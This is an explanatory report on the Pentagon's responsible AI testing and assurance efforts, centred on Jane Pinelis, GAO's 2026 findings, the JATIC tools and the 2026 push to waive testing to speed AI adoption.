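Reliable is the easiest principle to translate into tests because it closely matches what testers already measure. Responsible is the hardest. An auditor can confirm that an officer signed an approval, but a signature is poor evidence that the officer exercised care. Error rates are easy to compare, but to test whether a system is equitable, someone must first decide which groups and which errors matter. If a detector mistakes civilian trucks for military ones more often in one region than another, someone must also decide how large a gap is tolerable. Traceable falls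 in between because records are easier to audit than people's understanding of the system.

By July 2022 the office had become more cautious about numbers. The CDAO said there would be no "magic" figures for responsible AI requirements, and that programmes would have to argue how they had reduced their risks. This is compatible with Pinelis's 2020 remarks, which were about measures for individual products and not a universal pass mark, but the CDAO's position relies more on argument. The CDAO also said the principles depend on one another in operation. For example, making an operator confirm every detection might strengthen human responsibility but make the system too slow to be effective.

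The office planned to treat responsible AI like any other requirement, such as performance, reliability or safety. Few people understood both ethics and testing, so the office was creating tools that would let ordinary staff draft a defensible evaluation plan for the experts to review and adjust.

### The Pathway, the Toolkit and Pinelis's part in them

The wider programme began before Pinelis took charge of it. In May 2021 Deputy Secretary Hicks issued a memo that, MeriTalk reported, laid out the ethical principles, tenets for putting them into practice and the steps the department would take. The six tenets covered governance, warfighter trust, the product and acquisition lifecycle, the validation of requirements, the wider responsible AI ecosystem and the workforce. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway* of June 2022 turned the tenets into a work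 plan.

The Pathway assigned its 64 lines of effort to offices across the department, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The CDAO was to supply guidance and policy. The armed services and defence agencies were to carry out much of the work and find the people and money for it themselves. The Pathway's stated purpose was to speed up adoption by using trust to overcome hesitancy, which was close to Pinelis's own argument.

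Pinelis's role in the Pathway was mainly to put it into practice, and none of her biographies credits her with writing it. A biography on Underline, a site that hosts conference talks, says she led the team responsible for building responsible AI principles into the department's practices. Diane Staheli, whom GovernmentCIO Media identified in June 2022 as the CDAO's chief of responsible AI, ran that work day to day.

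The Responsible AI Toolkit followed in November 2023, after Pinelis had left. A DoD Inspector General review of how the CDAO governs AI (2024) lists it as a deliverable of the Pathway. Project teams can choose to use it to identify, track and improve how well their projects follow the ethical principles and good practice. It came from the programme Pinelis had led, but there is no sign that she wrote it.

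The assurance documents contain little about autonomous weapons. Kapusta and colleagues mention Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, as an example of the rules that ethics and legal offices check, but they don't explain how an assurance case would meet it. The 2021 memo called for cooperation with allies to advance "global norms grounded in shared values". Pinelis made the narrower and more practical claim that an ally needs evidence suited to it.

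### What GAO found in 2026

GAO's report is the best outside check on how far the programme got. Between June and August 2025 it surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon, including all the department's armed services, and asked each about one AI project. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reported that all ten had taken at least one step on governance, and nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to. But four said none of their project's requirements matched the responsible AI tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment.

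Five years after Pinelis said each product needed measurable ethical requirements, four of the ten projects surveyed had none that their own officials could match to the tenets. Her prediction that the department would hold back until it had solved this problem looks wrong, since the projects included automatic target recognition. Her office had also pressed for monitoring after fielding, but the survey suggests this had not become routine.

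In a third result, six officials said they had identified risks in using their systems, and four said they had not. Because a programme of this kind exists to find risks, the four negative answers are arguably the more worrying ones.

GAO said that the ten projects it reviewed can't represent the 378 that the CDAO knew of in February 2026. In NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said that some of the ten were at an early stage. Some of the obstacles were practical. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the Marine Corps told GAO that responsible AI tools weren't available on classified systems, and the Air Force said that companies' proprietary models gave it too little insight into their data and algorithms. This lack of insight is a serious problem for the traceable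 principle, because testers can't audit data and algorithms that vendors won't disclose.

GAO's findings about the central office were worse. A 2023 memo had authorised ten responsible AI posts at the CDAO, including an ethicist, but by February 2026 the office had filled three. Officials said they were unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. The Responsible AI Working Council, which was supposed to coordinate the work across the department, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four parts of the department told GAO that collaboration could have helped with problems they ran into during the gap. In April 2026, 29 of the Pathway's 64 lines of effort were still unfinished.

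Most of this happened after Pinelis left in the first half of 2023. She can't be blamed for the council's lapse or the vacancies of 2026. Responsibility for the unfinished lines of effort is harder to assign, because a count from April 2026 doesn't show how much had been done by the time she left.

Other weaknesses existed while she was in charge. The council had operated since May 2021 without a charter setting out its duties or how often it should meet, which made it easier for meetings to stop. The tenets came in a memo, which Czyz stressed was not a binding department instruction. The CDAO's own charter was due by 1 June 2022 but was still a draft two years later, which the DoD Inspector General said left the office's responsibilities unclear. Pinelis didn't write the memo, and other offices were responsible for the CDAO charter, but these weaknesses meant she was asking programmes to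 follow principles with little formal power behind them.

Critics raised related problems during her tenure. In 2022 GAO found that the Pentagon's AI strategies and plans did not fully describe resources, investments and risks, as MeriTalk reported. GAO later accepted that the department's 2023 strategy met the intent of its recommendation. At the September 2022 workshop, Heather Frase of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, said there was no standard method for assessing trustworthiness across AI products. She added that test design relies on past knowledge of a system, and that AI mostly lacks the kind of knowledge built up over radar's 80 years of gradual change. She proposed a shared store of test results and a tiered scheme, like the one for medical devices, that would require more evidence for riskier systems. Pinelis did not speak at the workshop and seems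 to have published no reply, though the CDAO's shared tools and guidance partly addressed the first proposal.

In October 2026, GAO asked the Pentagon to give the council a charter and to address the staffing of the responsible AI office. The Pentagon agreed by email to do both. According to NPR, it had done neither by 22 October and did not respond when asked for a timeline.

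## Whether testing slows or speeds military adoption of AI

Jane Pinelis's office had little formal power over programmes, so it had to give them a reason to spend time on testing. Pinelis gave a competitive reason in her October 2021 slides, which called testing an opportunity for "asymmetric advantage", meaning a strength that an opponent can't easily match. She wrote that the Pentagon should develop AI "fast enough and better" and did not need to be the fastest. Elliott repeated the phrase in August 2022.

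Pinelis accepted that testing can take too long. At a government technology event in August 2020, she called for "testing at the speed of relevance" and said her team didn't want to take so long that a system became irrelevant to the people who needed it (MeriTalk, 2020). Her testers worked alongside the developers and kept testing and revising a product until it was good enough.

Her argument depends on early tests finding faults while they are cheap to fix, the resulting evidence leading users to trust the systems, and that trust leading people to use them.

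There is some support for the first link. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) reported that testing often just reveals problems that began earlier, usually with optimistic assumptions about how the system would perform, even though weapon programmes often blame testing for their delays. GAO added that traditional testing, which reacts to problems late in development, does little to speed delivery. Its findings therefore support the early, repeated testing that Pinelis wanted, not testing in general. They also come mostly from large weapon programmes, which expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability. Late faults may be cheaper to fix in software than in these programmes.

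The evidence on trust is thinner. In a DARPA programme on autonomous air combat, expert test pilots often overrode the AI too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* cites this case to argue for early tests of people and AI together. The case shows that distrust can stop people using a system, but not that test results would have changed the pilots' minds. A polished demonstration can also lead people to trust a system, even an unreliable one.

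Testing gets a working system to a unit sooner if it takes less time than it saves on later repairs. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new system has a 40% chance of a serious fault, and that a test catches three-quarters of such faults. A fault takes two months to fix before fielding and twelve months afterwards. Testing then prevents an average delay of 0.4 × 0.75 × (12 − 2) = 3 months, so any test shorter than three months saves time on average.

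If the system is instead a chatbot on a central server, and engineers can restore the old version in a week, a longer test prevents a delay of only 0.4 × 0.75 × 7 days, or about two days. That saving alone doesn't justify the test. But this calculation leaves out the harm a fault does before anyone notices it, which may be trivial for a chatbot that drafts emails and very serious for one that helps choose targets.

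### What fast testing required

Programmes can't test quickly if each one has to build its own tools. *CDAO JATIC*, by Kitware, a contractor on the CDAO's testing software, described the Pentagon's testing as fragmented, with different programmes developing tools that might not work together. Pinelis wanted shared test harnesses, common test data and the computing infrastructure to run automated analyses.

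She also wanted testing to be easy to buy. In February 2021 the JAIC sought bids for standing agreements with companies that could test AI. Nextgov's *JAIC Seeks Test and Evaluation Services for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reported a ceiling of more than $249 million. Pinelis said that such contracts would help technology cross the "valley of death", where promising prototypes fail to become fielded products. According to Inside Defense, she told an industry audience that "anyone in the department" would be able to order testing, and that the JAIC could achieve scale only through contracts that others could use too.

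A year later the JAIC announced agreements worth up to $15 million each with 79 vendors, 44 of them small businesses. Their services ranged from building datasets to operational testing. According to a CDAO information sheet, the office's experts help customers with requirements and market research before they place an order. The announcement doesn't give the number of orders, so it doesn't show how much testing the rest of the department bought.

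Finding trained people was harder than arranging contracts. Pinelis and DOT&E were drawing up a roadmap that called for a workforce trained in both AI and testing, along with new test methods, shared infrastructure and long-term work with industry, universities and allies. Her slides gave 2023, about two years away, as the date for these methods to spread across the whole department.

The main product was the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, or JATIC, a set of compatible software tools for testing AI models. Elliott presented it in August 2022, while Pinelis headed the assurance directorate. One tool, Themis, is a test harness that accepts vendors' models in a standard "black box" format, so testers can compare products without seeing their inner workings. Another, the Applied Physics Laboratory's VORTEX, tests models on streaming video. According to the CDAO's *Test and Evaluation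 of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), by 2024 the tools also included software that measures drift in datasets and software that simulates realistic changes in sensor images.

On an undated page, *Testing and Evaluation*, the CDAO offers programmes JATIC and its four testing frameworks. A team that uses these tools should be able to start testing sooner than one that has to write its own, but the CDAO doesn't say in its descriptions how much time they save. At the end of his 2022 presentation, Elliott asked his audience how their programmes tested AI and whether the tools were valuable to them.

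### The case for moving first

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth saw testing very differently. In the January AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Pentagon, he listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" to eliminate. He created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute, and he told the CDAO to get the latest AI models to users within 30 days of their public release. Days later, he said in a speech at SpaceX that the department now treated barriers such as testing as "operational risks" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*).

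Hegseth argued that military AI is a race in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". According to GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*, Emil Michael, the under secretary whose office runs the board, said that speed "defines victory in the AI era".

This argument has merit because troops have to manage without a useful system while testers examine it, and some may die as a result. A test report records the AI's mistakes but usually not the harm caused by waiting. If an enemy updates its drones every month, a defence that takes a year to approve may be obsolete when it arrives. Hegseth made a similar point about weapons in November 2025, when he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

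Use in the field can also reveal things that a test range can't. Hegseth wanted operators to try AI tools, report back within days and receive updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". A commentary in War on the Rocks warns that if technical assurance proves elusive, insisting on it could lead to massive investment in systems that the military can never fully field. It considers letting operators define trustworthiness instead, and measuring it by adoption.

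Part of this is compatible with Pinelis's views, since she also favoured repeated small tests and quick revision. Kane and Chaudhry, who criticised the strategy in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026), still wrote that many of the barriers were "long overdue for removal". Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) noted that the Biden administration's 2023 strategy had already emphasised rapid adoption of commercial models.

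The main disagreement is over what to do when test evidence isn't ready on time. Under the 2026 strategy, the board can waive testing requirements that aren't set by law, and officials report on how quickly they deploy AI. Hegseth also ordered measures of how much people use each system and how it affects missions, and said these would largely decide future funding. Usage is a poor measure of quality, because an analyst who accepts nearly every false detection would still count as a heavy user. Mission impact is a better measure, but someone has to work out how much of it came from the AI.

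The strategy's early results don't settle the argument. Kane and Chaudhry reported that the department missed its July deadline for initial demonstrations of its seven priority projects and had said nothing about their status. Removing barriers had not been enough to deliver the projects on schedule, but the reason can't be known without an explanation from the department.

### Fewer independent testers

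Eight months before the strategy, Hegseth had cut the staff of DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent testing office and Pinelis's partner on the roadmap. His memo of 27 May 2025 reduced its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), 106 of the original posts were filled. Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year and said a review had found functions that were redundant or not required by law. By January 2026 the number of authorised posts had risen to 45.

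GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. Staff told GAO that they had to cover more programmes, some outside their expertise. A halt to one support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months. The number of programmes on DOT&E's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, although some left because they had finished testing or the Pentagon had cancelled them.

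The gap was widest in the "middle tier" of acquisition, a faster route for fielding new equipment. According to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), DOT&E oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 such efforts in February 2026, even though it had received $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to expand this work. Staff feared that the armed services could use the faster route to avoid testing that the law requires for major programmes.

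GAO identified a greater risk of fielding weapons with undocumented faults, but it did not confirm a case of this or assess AI separately. Still, the reorganisation eliminated two directorates, one of which had handled emerging technologies, so it very likely affected AI too. Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, linked the cut to the CDAO's contracts for frontier models. In DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, she said proper testing typically takes much longer than the timescales of those contracts.

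In August 2025 the Pentagon also made the CDAO report to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering instead of the deputy secretary. The Congressional Research Service called this "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, the JAIC's first director, said it signaled to the force that AI wasn't a priority. Supporters said it would bring research closer to deployment. In May 2026 Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the change had helped his office move faster, partly because it no longer had to run its own business office. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the example is plausible.

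The concentration of authority may matter more for testing. The same under secretary now oversees developmental testing, the CDAO and the board that can waive testing requirements. DOT&E remains outside that chain of command, which makes its loss of staff more serious.

In June 2026, President Trump gave assurance a more prominent place by making it one of four pillars of national security AI in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He required "rigorous" measures that included testing and evaluation. The Secretary of War (acting through the director of the National Security Agency) and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days to submit standard testing methods for review. Trump also called for a plan that would include an AI test range, if Congress provided the money. But the first pillar was adoption, which meant "eliminating unnecessary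 barriers to rapid deployment", and the memorandum gives no criteria for deciding which barriers are unnecessary.

NSPM-11 also uses "assurance" more broadly than Pinelis's office did. In the memorandum, it includes making sure that no company can disable or materially change a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. That is a reasonable aim, but a contract clause can't replace testing to find out how often the system is wrong.

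Kane and Chaudhry objected that the memorandum named no office responsible for assurance and provided no funding for it. This is slightly too harsh, because the order for testing methods names the officials who must produce them. But it doesn't specify who will apply those methods to each new model or who can stop a deployment when the results are bad.

### Why language models are the hard case

Language models increase the conflict between speed and testing. An object detector does one job, but staff may use a language model to summarise intelligence, write code and draft plans. Success in one of these tasks is weak evidence of success in the others. The vendor may also replace the model within months. A single test before deployment therefore covers only some of the model's uses, and its results apply only to that version.

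Test results for one model may also not predict well how the next will perform. Kane and Chaudhry cited HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark on which leading models invented facts in answer to roughly 27% to 85% of short factual queries. Newer models have since replaced those, but the wide range is a reason to test each replacement.

The workload is large but not impossible. Suppose a headquarters uses a model for 20 kinds of task, and testers want 300 clean trials of each, enough to rule out failure rates above about 1%. That means 6,000 trials for every new version. A test harness could run them overnight, but if a person has to spend five minutes checking each answer, scoring takes 500 hours, about a month's work for three people. Testers could meet a 30-day deadline if the test questions, software and scorers were ready in advance, but they would have little time to learn whether staff rely on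 the model too much. The 30-day target therefore increases the value of the shared tools and trained testers that Pinelis wanted.

AI can do some of the testing work. Freeman, Robert and Wojton, three specialists in defence testing and software, wrote that generative AI can automate the design of test cases and make software testing faster, but that military software is harder to verify when it has such models built in. If a language model also scores the answers of the system being tested, testers have to check a sample of its scores by hand.

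It isn't clear what Pinelis thought about the military use of language models. She discussed AI assurance on TechSequences in June 2023 and the Pentagon's deployment of AI on ChinaTalk that August, but the published descriptions of those interviews don't mention language models. The clearest warning from the Pentagon in that period came from Craig Martell, then head of the CDAO, who cautioned against using them without effective ways to validate them, according to The Decoder's *Top Pentagon official warns against use of generative AI in military*.

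### Wartime use and the missing comparison

Kane and Chaudhry wrote that in 2026 US forces used Anthropic's Claude, a language model, through Palantir's Maven Smart System to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran. This shows that the military can adopt AI quickly, but not whether testing sped up or slowed adoption. Pinelis's work on early Maven took place years before and is not evidence about the version used in 2026.

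The strike on a school in Minab doesn't settle the question either, because its causes are disputed. Press reports blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, while Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. A model could pass every test and still give a commander wrong information if the intelligence it received was out of date. If people relied too much on the AI, better tests of the people and the system together might have helped.

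No published data seem to compare the time the Pentagon spends testing AI with the failures avoided or the adoption gained. GAO's 2025 report comes closest, but it checks policies and programme documents against the practices of leading companies rather than measuring that trade-off. Part of the difficulty is that, as the Army War College article *From Reliability to Fit* puts it, "Faster is easy to measure; however, better is not."

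The Barrier Removal Board could supply some of the missing evidence by recording every testing waiver it grants. Analysts could then compare projects with and without waivers on when they reached users, how often they failed and whether they were still in use a year later. Urgent or low-risk projects would probably receive more waivers, so analysts would have to match similar projects to avoid a misleading comparison, perhaps using propensity scores, a method in which Pinelis specialised.
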